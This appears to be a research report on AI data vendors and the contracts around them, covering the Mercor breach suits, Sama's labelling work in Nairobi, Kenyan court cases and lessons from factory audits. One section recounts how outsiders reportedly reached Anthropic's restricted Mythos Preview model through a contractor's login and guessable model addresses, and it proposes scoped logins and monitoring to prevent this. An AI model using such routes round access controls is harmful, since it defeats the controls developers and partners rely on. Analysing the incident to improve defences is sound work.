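Plaintiffs filed the first suits on 1 April, the day after Mercor disclosed the breach. By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to Wall Street Journal text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These overlap with earlier and later suits over working conditions.

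| Case | Filed | Accused | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill | April 2026, California | Mercor | Basic security measures were missing |
| Esson | April 2026, California | Mercor | It failed to protect tax forms that workers had to submit |
| White and Beltran | April 2026, Texas | Mercor, BerriAI, Delve and ten unnamed AI companies | Fake certificates, and misuse of data from workers' screens |
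| White | May 2026, Texas | Mercor | It wrongly classed more than 30,000 workers as contractors |
| Cox | October 2025, California | Mercor and OpenAI | They wrongly classed AI trainers as contractors and monitored their computers |

Lisa Gill alleges that Mercor had no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and did not encrypt sensitive data or change passwords regularly. NaTivia Esson, who worked for Mercor for a year, says she submitted a tax form with her personal details each time she got new work.

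According to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*, the plaintiffs' claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract, which is a contract that a court infers from how the parties behaved. Esson's facts fit the implied-contract claim, because a company that requires a tax form before it gives someone work has arguably promised to protect the form. If a court agrees, Mercor would have a contractual duty to keep the workers' data secure, which its published terms did not include.

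White and Beltran make the most far-reaching claims, arguing that Insightful captured other companies' trade secrets, medical data and banking details from workers' screens, and that Mercor passed this material to AI companies for training. Mercor tells workers that the program does not access their files or personal data unless they open them while the timer is running. Even on Mercor's account, a tool meant to protect clients creates a store of sensitive images that Mercor must also protect. Like White and Beltran, Cox seeks to hold a company above Mercor in the chain liable. Neither case depends on the developer's contract with Mercor, so the lack of privity is less of an obstacle.

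None of these allegations has been proved, and no ruling or settlement in the breach suits appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In the separate misclassification case, Mercor asked the Texas court in June to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, 2026). A similar request could split the breach suits into individual claims. ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting claimants, says the worker agreement requires arbitration, so the firm is preparing large numbers of individual claims.

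Any settlement may be small in any case. Compliance Hub cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payments were $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people, that would total $40,000 to $200,000. Mercor was reportedly on course for more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Passports and facial data are more sensitive than most stolen records, so a settlement could be well above that range. But unless it is far higher, Mercor had much more to fear from losing Meta's business than from its workers' claims.

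### How outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to a small group of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members of a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg first reported the story, and Fortune (2026) presented both Bloomberg's account and Anthropic's response.

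| Point | What Anthropic confirmed in April | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders got in | It was investigating a report that they had | They had, and still had access |
| The route | The report concerned a vendor's environment | One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was |
| The Mercor breach | Not confirmed | Leaked details about Anthropic's practices helped with the guess |
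| The effects | No evidence of any effect on its own systems | Regular use, but not for cyberattacks |

Anthropic did not name the vendor in that statement. Mercor reportedly contributed only by leaking information that made the guess easier. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) cites the group itself as the source of this claim. The group said it also used its knowledge of the address format for earlier models, so it might have guessed correctly without the leak.

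An address should be useless without a valid login, so the contractor's access probably mattered more than anything stolen from Mercor. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said the users had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, blamed a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials. Both were commenting from outside, but if they are right, a login issued for one job also gave access to Anthropic's most restricted model, because nothing checked whether that user was entitled to it.

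In its April statements, Anthropic did not say what the contractor's account was supposed to give access to, whether the contractor had broken an agreement, or when the access ended. It is very unlikely that the contractor had permission to share the access, since Anthropic's usage policy forbids passing on access by unauthorised means and a vendor's contract would normally forbid it too. The other members of the group may not have signed any agreement.

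### What would have stopped the access

The key stolen from METR in the same spring worked for three weeks but gave access only to public models. In the Mythos case, according to Bloomberg, one contractor's access was enough to reach a model meant for a few partners. METR and Anthropic's vendor may have made much the same promises about confidentiality, but the credentials differed in how much they gave access to.

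Monitoring worked poorly in both cases. If Bloomberg is right, the group used Mythos Preview from launch day until the press reported the access. An alert for use by any account not on a list of permitted accounts should have exposed most of the group's activity on the first day, though it would have been less useful if the contractor's own account was on the list.

Fairly simple measures might also have limited the damage at Mercor. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, so a company that waited a day before installing any new version would have missed them, though it would also have received security fixes a day late. Access keys that expire within hours could have shortened the intruder's week inside Mercor, unless the intruder had already found another way in.

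None of these measures requires a lawsuit or even a breach of contract. A security clause determines who is to blame and may let the developer suspend the work, as Meta did, but by then the passports have been copied.

Defenders of contracts can reasonably reply that vendors adopt expensive controls because their clients demand them. Mercor's behaviour after the breach supports this. By June it had audited the outside software it depends on, tightened its network controls, brought in independent researchers to attack its systems and set up round-the-clock monitoring. It also reported that it now regularly rotates all its credentials, one of the measures Gill says it had neglected. Mercor presented these changes as part of being a trusted partner to its customers, and losing Meta's work must have made them more urgent.

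But the same clients could have left before March, and the threat of losing them did not prevent the breach. A vendor pays for controls every month, while a breach may never happen, and a client usually can't see whether the vendor has skimped. A general promise of "reasonable security" does little to change this. A contract is more likely to work if it specifies the control and the evidence the vendor must provide, for example: "Each worker shall have a separate login that opens only the models listed for that worker's project and expires after 24 hours. Vendor shall send Developer the access log every day."

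Developers can impose some controls without the vendor's help, such as limiting which accounts can open a model on their own servers. Mercor imposed a similar control on its own workers on 17 July, when it blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. It has not linked the change to the breach. The block appears before the login form loads and Mercor grants no individual exceptions, so it applies even to workers who have never read the rules.

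Such controls are weakest against an authorized user who lets friends watch or type. Restricting the login's permissions limits what the friends can reach, and monitoring may reveal odd working hours, but neither reliably prevents the sharing. The agreement with the contractor matters more in this case, because fear of losing the job may be the main reason the user doesn't share access.

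## Sama's work in Nairobi for OpenAI and Meta

Meta paused its work with Mercor after criminals stole data from the company. It stopped working with Sama, an outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, after Sama's workers told journalists what they saw on their screens. Sama is headquartered in San Francisco and also employs people in Uganda and India. It began as a non-profit that created technology jobs and still describes itself as an ethical supplier.

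OpenAI also used Sama, in 2021 and 2022. In Sama's work for both OpenAI and Meta, the obligation most at risk was to protect workers from harmful material.

### OpenAI's contracts of 2021 and 2022

Sama's work for OpenAI ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and does not show how OpenAI treats its vendors today. But outsiders have rarely seen so much of the paperwork between a developer and a data vendor. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama and on interviews with four of the workers.

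OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a filter that would stop ChatGPT from producing violent, hateful or sexually abusive text. From November 2021, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some with graphic descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide. Around three dozen workers did the labelling under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

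OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which TIME's figures put at six to nine times the workers' take-home pay. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. That is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, but Sama and the workers also disagreed about more basic facts.

| Point | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
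| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages to label in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

A worker would have about two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, or nearly eight minutes at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. Workers said that pressure to produce more also kept them from attending counselling. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. A contract that promises counselling should also lower the quota to allow time for it, because workers may not attend if doing so makes them miss a target.

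OpenAI told TIME that its "previous understanding" had included one-to-one counselling, a limit on exposure to explicit content, a right to refuse any work without penalty, and special training for workers who handled sensitive material. TIME does not quote any contract term that covers these protections. If they were only an understanding, Sama may not have broken any promise to OpenAI. If they were in the contracts, OpenAI could have enforced them, but only once it knew what was happening in Nairobi. The workers generally could not have enforced them. OpenAI's current supplier code includes several of these protections.

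### The dispute over illegal images

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some were in a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse.

Sama said its agreement to collect images had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and called the episode a miscommunication. It said it never opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

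Neither company pointed to a written instruction that excluded illegal images from the start. A company also needs a label for material it wants to reject, so the category label does not prove that OpenAI ordered the images. But a vendor can easily misread a list of categories that comes without a list of exclusions.

Sama said the staff who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels. It dismissed them and introduced new checks. The same danger exists wherever a contract tells workers to follow whatever instructions a project displays, because the client can use those instructions to leave out a safety rule or add a forbidden task. A contract can guard against forbidden tasks by listing the material nobody may collect and stating that no later instruction overrides the list.

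Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. It told TIME that it did so because of the image request. Workers said managers had told them that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content, and that a TIME investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook had prompted the decision. TIME published that investigation on 14 February 2022, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. All three reasons may have contributed.

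Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. The most junior had earned a basic salary of $170 a month plus about $70 for handling explicit content, so those of them who moved lost nearly 30 percent of their pay. One worker recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

### Intimate footage from Meta's glasses

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would give up text labelling and content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and concentrate on computer vision, which involves teaching software to interpret images. Its staff still encountered disturbing material, because the computer vision work came to include footage from Meta's AI glasses.

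Two Swedish newspapers published workers' accounts of that footage on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*. The workers labelled images and video and checked whether the glasses' AI assistant had answered questions properly. They said they had seen people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline described one case in which a man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom and filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing.

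*Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta acknowledged contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI, but said it filters the data first to protect users' privacy. If the workers' accounts are accurate, that filter let a great deal through. Flow-down clauses could not have fixed this, because they pass a client's demands to subcontractors, and the fault was in the data the client sent. The workers needed Meta to promise that it would remove intimate footage before it reached them and act quickly when they flagged a clip.

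Sama's workers apparently had no mechanism for flagging footage that seemed to have been filmed without consent, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

Thirty former workers, some of them from the glasses project, have since sued Meta and Sama in Kenya. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a schedule the workers filed in court. The schedule set a seven-hour day with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. By January 2026, the day had grown to eight hours and 26 minutes, and the break had shrunk to 30 minutes. If the documents are genuine, Sama lengthened its workers' exposure by about a fifth while cutting their time to recover.

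Some details of the lawsuit are hard to reconcile. The claimants seek 100 million shillings each and 3.6 billion in total, which would be correct for 36 claimants. One of them also complains of longer shifts from June 2026, two months after the main redundancies.

### Three accounts of why the contract ended

Meta paused its work with Sama in March and then ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta project. The Next Web reports that they had six days' notice, though one claimant says he was dismissed on 30 April.

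The reason Meta gave the BBC was that Sama "don't meet our standards", but Meta did not specify which standards. It also said that it had paused the work while it looked into the workers' claims, that users' photos and videos are private, and that users clearly consent to human review.

Sama said it had consistently met the operational, security and quality standards of all its clients, and that nobody had notified it of any failure. According to TechCabal, Sama tried unsuccessfully to persuade Meta to keep the jobs. It offered the affected staff counselling and help with the transition.

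Many workers see the decision as a punishment. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken to people on the project, told the BBC that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to the allegation.

The timing partly supports the workers. Less than seven weeks passed between the newspaper reports and the redundancy notices, and by Meta's own account the pause was a response to what the workers had said. It remains disputed whether Meta objected to how Sama handled the footage or to the public hearing about it. If the standard was confidentiality, Meta and Wambalo may be describing the same decision, since a leak to journalists could breach Sama's contract.

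Meta could settle much of this by naming the standard it used, and published criteria would also help. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores companies on pay, conditions and other aspects of work, published an assessment of Sama four months before the termination (Fairwork, 2025). Clients, investors and workers can all read it, but only Meta and perhaps Sama know what Meta's test was.

Confidentiality obligations did reach individual workers. Muthoni reports that the non-disclosure agreement still bound employees after it ended, and that an exit form forbade them to discuss the company or their work for five years. On 5 March, a Sama manager told staff to refer all questions from journalists to the company and "not comment or provide any information". The message did not mention regulators, but an employee who had signed a ban on disclosing anything might not have felt free to contact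 one either. The claimants want the court to declare the non-disclosure agreement void.

### The regulators and the American class action

The reports led to two official inquiries and a lawsuit, all at an early stage when last reported. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta in early March, calling the report "concerning" and asking how the company handles the footage. Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to Hapa Kenya. When the BBC covered the redundancies on 30 April, it reported no findings from either regulator.

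On 4 March, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a US class action against Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the glasses. They say the companies promised a product "designed for privacy, controlled by you" but failed to disclose that a contractor in Kenya would watch the recordings. Meta's terms do state that its review of conversations with its AI "can be automated or manual", so Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought Meta's legal liability was unclear. He was more worried about bystanders, because US privacy law mainly protects the people who wear the glasses.

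Data protection law, which sets its own conditions for passing personal data to subcontractors, may therefore change how Meta handles footage. But the two inquiries and the class action mainly concern the people in the recordings. The workers who had to watch the recordings and who lost their jobs have to rely on the Kenyan courts.

### Why Kenyan courts let workers sue their employer's client

The Kenyan litigation arose from Sama's earlier work for Meta, moderating Facebook posts between 2019 and 2023. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in May 2022. In March 2023, a larger group sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm that took over the moderation. They claimed that Sama had dismissed them unfairly and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Some reports put the group at 43 people, and others at between 183 and 187.

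According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the workers claimed at the time that Meta and Sama had ended the moderation work to punish them for organising and speaking out. The two companies called it a redundancy.

The workers' employment contracts were with Sama, so under the rule of privity they would have had trouble suing Meta for breach of contract. They relied on employment law and the constitution instead. Motaung alleges violations of several rights, including his rights to dignity, privacy, fair pay and reasonable working conditions. He also alleges forced labour, because the job advertisements did not warn applicants about the material.

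Meta objected that it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland, does no business in Kenya and never employed the moderators. Nothias, a scholar at New York University, traces how the courts handled these objections. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a related case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray.

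| Date | Court and case | Ground for letting the case go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Labour court, Motaung | Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there |
| 2023 | Labour court, dismissed moderators | Meta was the "true employer", partly because moderators used its software |
| September 2024 | Court of Appeal, both cases | The labour court had jurisdiction to intervene |
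| April 2025 | High Court, Ethiopian case | Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued |

The first ground depends on a company's own sales, so it could apply to a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in Kenya but not to one that only buys labour there. The High Court's reasoning threatens developers more, because it relied on a facility that a contractor ran. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the moderation work in March 2023, but the petitioners had filed their case three months earlier, so closing an office may not end a case already filed. Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts, but this did not help Meta either.

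The "true employer" finding creates a dilemma for developers that want to enforce safety rules. Earlier cases suggest that a developer should issue each worker's login itself, collect the logs and stop unsafe work directly. But these steps give the developer much the same control over the working day as an employer has, and workers could use that control as evidence in court. A less involved developer is harder to sue but knows less about how the work is being done.

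But avoiding safety controls for this reason alone would be a mistake. A court may treat a limited login differently from hourly targets, and a developer can protect itself better by paying for decent working conditions than by refusing to check them.

### What the courts have not decided

No court has made a final decision on whether Meta is liable to the moderators. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024) says the appeal ruling means that Meta "can be held liable" for their treatment, but the ruling only allows the workers to try to prove that Meta is liable. The "true employer" finding also came before a trial.

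In 2023, while the case continued, the labour court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and halt the redundancies, and ordered Facebook to provide medical and psychological care. Meta agreed to mediation that August, with 21 days to reach a settlement. The mediation failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of buying time. In December, the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

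The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). In November, more than four years after Motaung sued, Ngugi (*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026) still described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed the moderators.

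The amount at stake is also unclear. TechCabal reports that the moderators want $1.6 billion, while Nothias says the petitioners in the Ethiopian case have requested a restitution fund of that size. If the moderators win, the court will have to decide how much to award for psychological harm. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, medical reports filed in their case found severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81 percent of those examined. Those examined were all suing, so the figure does not describe moderators in general, but it is strong evidence that many of these claimants are ill.

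### The bill on outsourcing firms

Kenya's parliament may make such cases much harder to bring. Two months after the Court of Appeal's decision, the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, put forward Senate Bill 51 (Mzalendo, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*). SOMO, the research organisation that published Silva's study, quotes the bill's central provision. An outsourcing company would be responsible for any claim an employee raises about the contract of service, and could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the work.

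SOMO concludes that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, agree that the change would effectively free foreign clients from legal responsibility. But the quoted words take a defence away from the outsourcing company without stating that its client is immune, so a court could still hold both companies liable. Meta would have a strong argument, though, that parliament had chosen to make the outsourcing firm responsible.

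Parliament was still considering the bill in December 2024, when President William Ruto told Sama's representatives at a public meeting that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take them to court again. If the provision does what it seems to do, Sama would instead face more of the claims, with fewer assets than Meta to pay them.

The bill's supporters describe it as a way to create jobs. Cheruiyot said that the trade ministry had collected requests from industry and that Kenya could attract investors while respecting its labour laws, according to Kenyans.co.ke. In the National Assembly, majority leader Kimani Ichung'wah said that clause 10 would recognise remote outsourcing workers as employees, allAfrica reports. That could benefit people who now work without a contract. But *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that labour leaders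 argued in a radio interview that clauses 10 to 12 shield multinational technology firms. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a law can give a worker a definite employer and also make it harder to sue anyone else.

Meta denies having advocated for the bill. In September 2025, tech workers asked the High Court to rule that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally. The petitioners blame lobbying by technology companies and their outsourcing agents, according to *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025). They also argue that the Senate did not give the public a proper say. Parliament approved the changes in August 2026, according to Otieno and colleagues, whose late October article does not mention a presidential signature.

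If the bill becomes law, a developer could closely supervise safety in a Kenyan office without much fear of becoming an employer. It would also have less reason to worry about the workers' health, because only the vendor would be liable for harm to them.

### Who pays when a client leaves

Ending a contract is a developer's quickest remedy, and sometimes the right one. If a vendor mishandles intimate recordings, every extra week exposes more people. The threat of losing a contract also pushes other vendors to be more careful, because they can see that Meta is willing to drop a large supplier within two months.

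At Sama, however, the remedy did little about the problem the workers had described. Meta's glasses still record, and someone still has to label the footage if Meta wants to train its AI the same way. When Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023, the work went first to Majorel and later to Ghana, according to SOMO. A new vendor may have better security, but it will receive the same kind of recordings unless Meta improves its filter.

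Most of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The Swedish newspapers quoted a few unnamed workers, but 1,108 people received redundancy notices. Anyone at the next vendor who notices a privacy problem now has to consider their colleagues' jobs as well as their own before reporting it. Even if Meta did not intend to punish anyone, workers elsewhere will probably conclude that reporting is dangerous. That makes other safety duties harder to enforce, because developers depend on workers to report problems that don't appear in logs.

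Sama's withdrawal from the OpenAI work had a similar but smaller effect. The company may have acted to protect its staff, but they still lost income, and some would have preferred to continue. The larger difference in 2022 was that Sama had other projects for most of them.

A contract could require a developer to keep funding workers' wages for a time after it stops the work. A developer might promise: "If Developer suspends or ends the work after a worker has raised a safety concern, Developer shall fund the affected workers' wages for 90 days." An Associated Press report carried by Newsday puts the moderators' pay at 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month. At that rate, three months' wages for 1,108 people would cost about $1.4 million. The glasses workers may have earned more or less, but the sum would be small for a company of Meta's size.

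The workers would have to be able to enforce such a promise, since a vendor that hopes to win the client back may not want to insist on it. Kenyan law is unsettled on whether outsiders can enforce a contract made for their benefit, so the developer should sign a short undertaking directly with the workers or put the money in a fund that an independent trustee controls. The clause would also need a limit to prevent abuse, such as covering only concerns raised before the developer announced its decision.

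Developers currently have little commercial reason to offer this, because vendors compete for their business and governments compete for the jobs. The Kenyan courts could give them the strongest reason by ruling that a client that controls the work is also responsible for how it ends.

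## What factory inspections show about audit rights

A developer that wants to know how a distant office treats its workers, or whether a test computer is offline, can ask for an audit right. Developers have published little about how they use such rights, but retailers have inspected foreign factories under similar clauses for more than thirty years. Courts have ruled on what those clauses oblige a buyer to do, and researchers have measured how reliable auditors' reports are.

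### A right to inspect without a duty to do so

In 1992, Wal-Mart wrote a code called "Standards for Suppliers" and made it part of its contracts with foreign suppliers. The code covered pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Under the heading "Right of Inspection", Wal-Mart stated that it "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory visits, to monitor the standards. A supplier that broke the standards or turned inspectors away could lose all its orders.

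Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California in 2005. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code, and that only 8 percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced. They also alleged that workers were coached on how to answer auditors, and that the low prices and short deadlines Wal-Mart set for suppliers forced them to break the code. In 2009 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit assumed that these allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of the case.

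In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw, workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers argued that Wal-Mart had promised the suppliers that it would monitor them, and that the workers could enforce this promise as third-party beneficiaries. The judges found no such promise, because the contract clause presented inspection as a right in its heading and set penalties for suppliers but none for Wal-Mart if it never inspected anyone. The suppliers had promised decent conditions, but a beneficiary can sue only the party that made the promise, so the workers would have to enforce that one against their own employers.

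The workers also argued that a company that sets out to protect people must do it carefully. The court replied that Wal-Mart had not undertaken to protect anybody, so any inspections it carried out were voluntary and created no duty. The inspections did not make Wal-Mart a joint employer either, because the inspectors only checked whether suppliers were keeping their contracts and did not have an employer's day-to-day control of the work.

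OpenAI's published right to review a supplier's records and facilities looks similar. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a worker would have no claim against OpenAI for never using it. The ruling also suggests that under California law, developers can inspect a vendor without becoming the employer of its staff. Kenyan courts don't have to follow the ruling, and they have already treated Meta's software as a sign of control.

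The ruling may protect a developer less when a model escapes from a test. Wal-Mart was accused of failing to stop its suppliers from mistreating their own workers, but a developer that hands over a model without safeguards has supplied the dangerous model.

A contract can create the missing duty in one sentence: "Developer shall inspect the labelling office every six months, and the workers there may enforce this clause." A developer has a reason to refuse, since it would be liable for any inspection it skipped.

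### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a non-profit's standard for working conditions. The auditor had overlooked the need for a working fire alarm and enough usable emergency exits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

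RINA had subcontracted the audit to a Karachi firm called RI&CA, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a legal organisation that worked with the survivors. The inspection ran from 25 June to 5 July. A programme to promote the clothing industry offered 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of such audits. Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* reports that the programme paid the full subsidy only if the factory got its certificate.

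The safety check therefore had its own subcontracting chain. A buyer that relied on the certificate had no contract with the people who had inspected the building. Developers can be in the same position when they rely on security certificates, such as those BerriAI obtained through Delve.

The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, had also arranged audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained. Either those auditors missed serious faults or the factory let the faults return within nine months.

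A Karachi court later treated the fire as arson. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*, in September 2020 the court sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life imprisonment, but did not sentence the owners. Arson does not explain why so many people could not get out. According to a computer simulation described in ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*, a few more exits, accessible stairways and signposted escape routes would have saved many lives.

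### How the claims against KiK and RINA ended

A survivor and three relatives of victims sued KiK in Dortmund in March 2015 for 30,000 euros each, according to The News International's *German court rejects suit over Pakistan's Baldia factory fire*. They argued that KiK itself owed them a duty of care and was also liable for the factory's negligence, as Clifford Chance's *The failure of the KiK case* (2019) explains. The court accepted jurisdiction and granted them legal aid in 2016.

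The court then applied Pakistani law, and an expert it appointed found that this law set a two-year time limit for claims. The claimants had sued two and a half years after the fire, so the court dismissed the case in January 2019. According to ECCHR's *Factory fire lawsuit shows* (2019), KiK had agreed beforehand not to raise the time limit but later relied on a legal opinion that this promise was void.

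In May 2019 an appeal court refused further legal aid because it saw no prospect of success, which effectively ended the case. The blog Dispute Resolution Germany notes that Germany's standard time limit for filing a suit is three years. The suit would therefore probably have been in time under German law.

No German court decided whether a buyer that has a factory audited owes the factory's workers anything, because a time limit barred the claim, as in the Virginia building case. A developer that signs an undertaking with workers abroad should therefore state in it how long they have to bring a claim, as far as the governing law allows.

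The survivors' groups and their allies also filed a complaint against RINA with the Italian government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA said it had followed the accreditation rules. The proposed settlement included $400,000 for those affected, about $1,550 for each of the 258 deaths that ECCHR counts. The complainants signed it, but RINA refused. The office could then only recommend a "humanitarian gesture", and RINA (2021) replied that it was arranging scholarships for children at Pakistani schools.

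### An agreement that unions could enforce

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing over 1,100 garment workers. In response, global brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which covered 2.5 million workers and sent disputes to binding arbitration. The unions were parties to the Accord, so they could enforce it without having to argue that they were third-party beneficiaries.

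Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began arbitrations against two brands in 2016. Each brand had to require its suppliers to make repairs by fixed deadlines. It also had to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. This second duty addresses the Wal-Mart workers' complaint that buyers demanded safety while paying too little for it.

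The tribunal agreed in September 2017 to hear the claims, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018. The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 per factory, plus $300,000 for a fund to support workers. By July 2018 both brands had met all the settlement terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

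These results are better than anything the Karachi families won in court, and they came within two years of filing. But because both brands settled, no tribunal decided whether they had broken the Accord. The brands' names are still confidential, which spared them publicity that might have deterred others. The model has also spread slowly. It took more than ten years to reach Pakistan, and most brands still rely mainly on ordinary audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Solidarity with survivors and a call on brands*.

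Developers could sign a similar agreement with an organisation of data workers, such as the union of African content moderators. The most valuable part to copy would be the duty to pay for safety. A developer that wants an isolation check before every test run would then have to pay for the extra hours. Developers seem unlikely to agree to this soon, though. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that the clothing brands signed under intense pressure after a disaster.

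### What happened when auditors no longer depended on the plant

Plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state regulator that covered 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, entered a new system, while the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

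- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that plants in the old system reported paying on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

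Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Misreporting was worse for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The average fee was too low to cover proper sampling and laboratory work, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

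The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a better choice of auditors cannot explain the result.

Average pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, against plants slightly over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

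Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they cannot tell which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### What predicts the violations that auditors report

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether suppliers followed the codes that buyers impose on them, and listed an average of 6.5 violations each. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for other differences, such as the size of the audit team.

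| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
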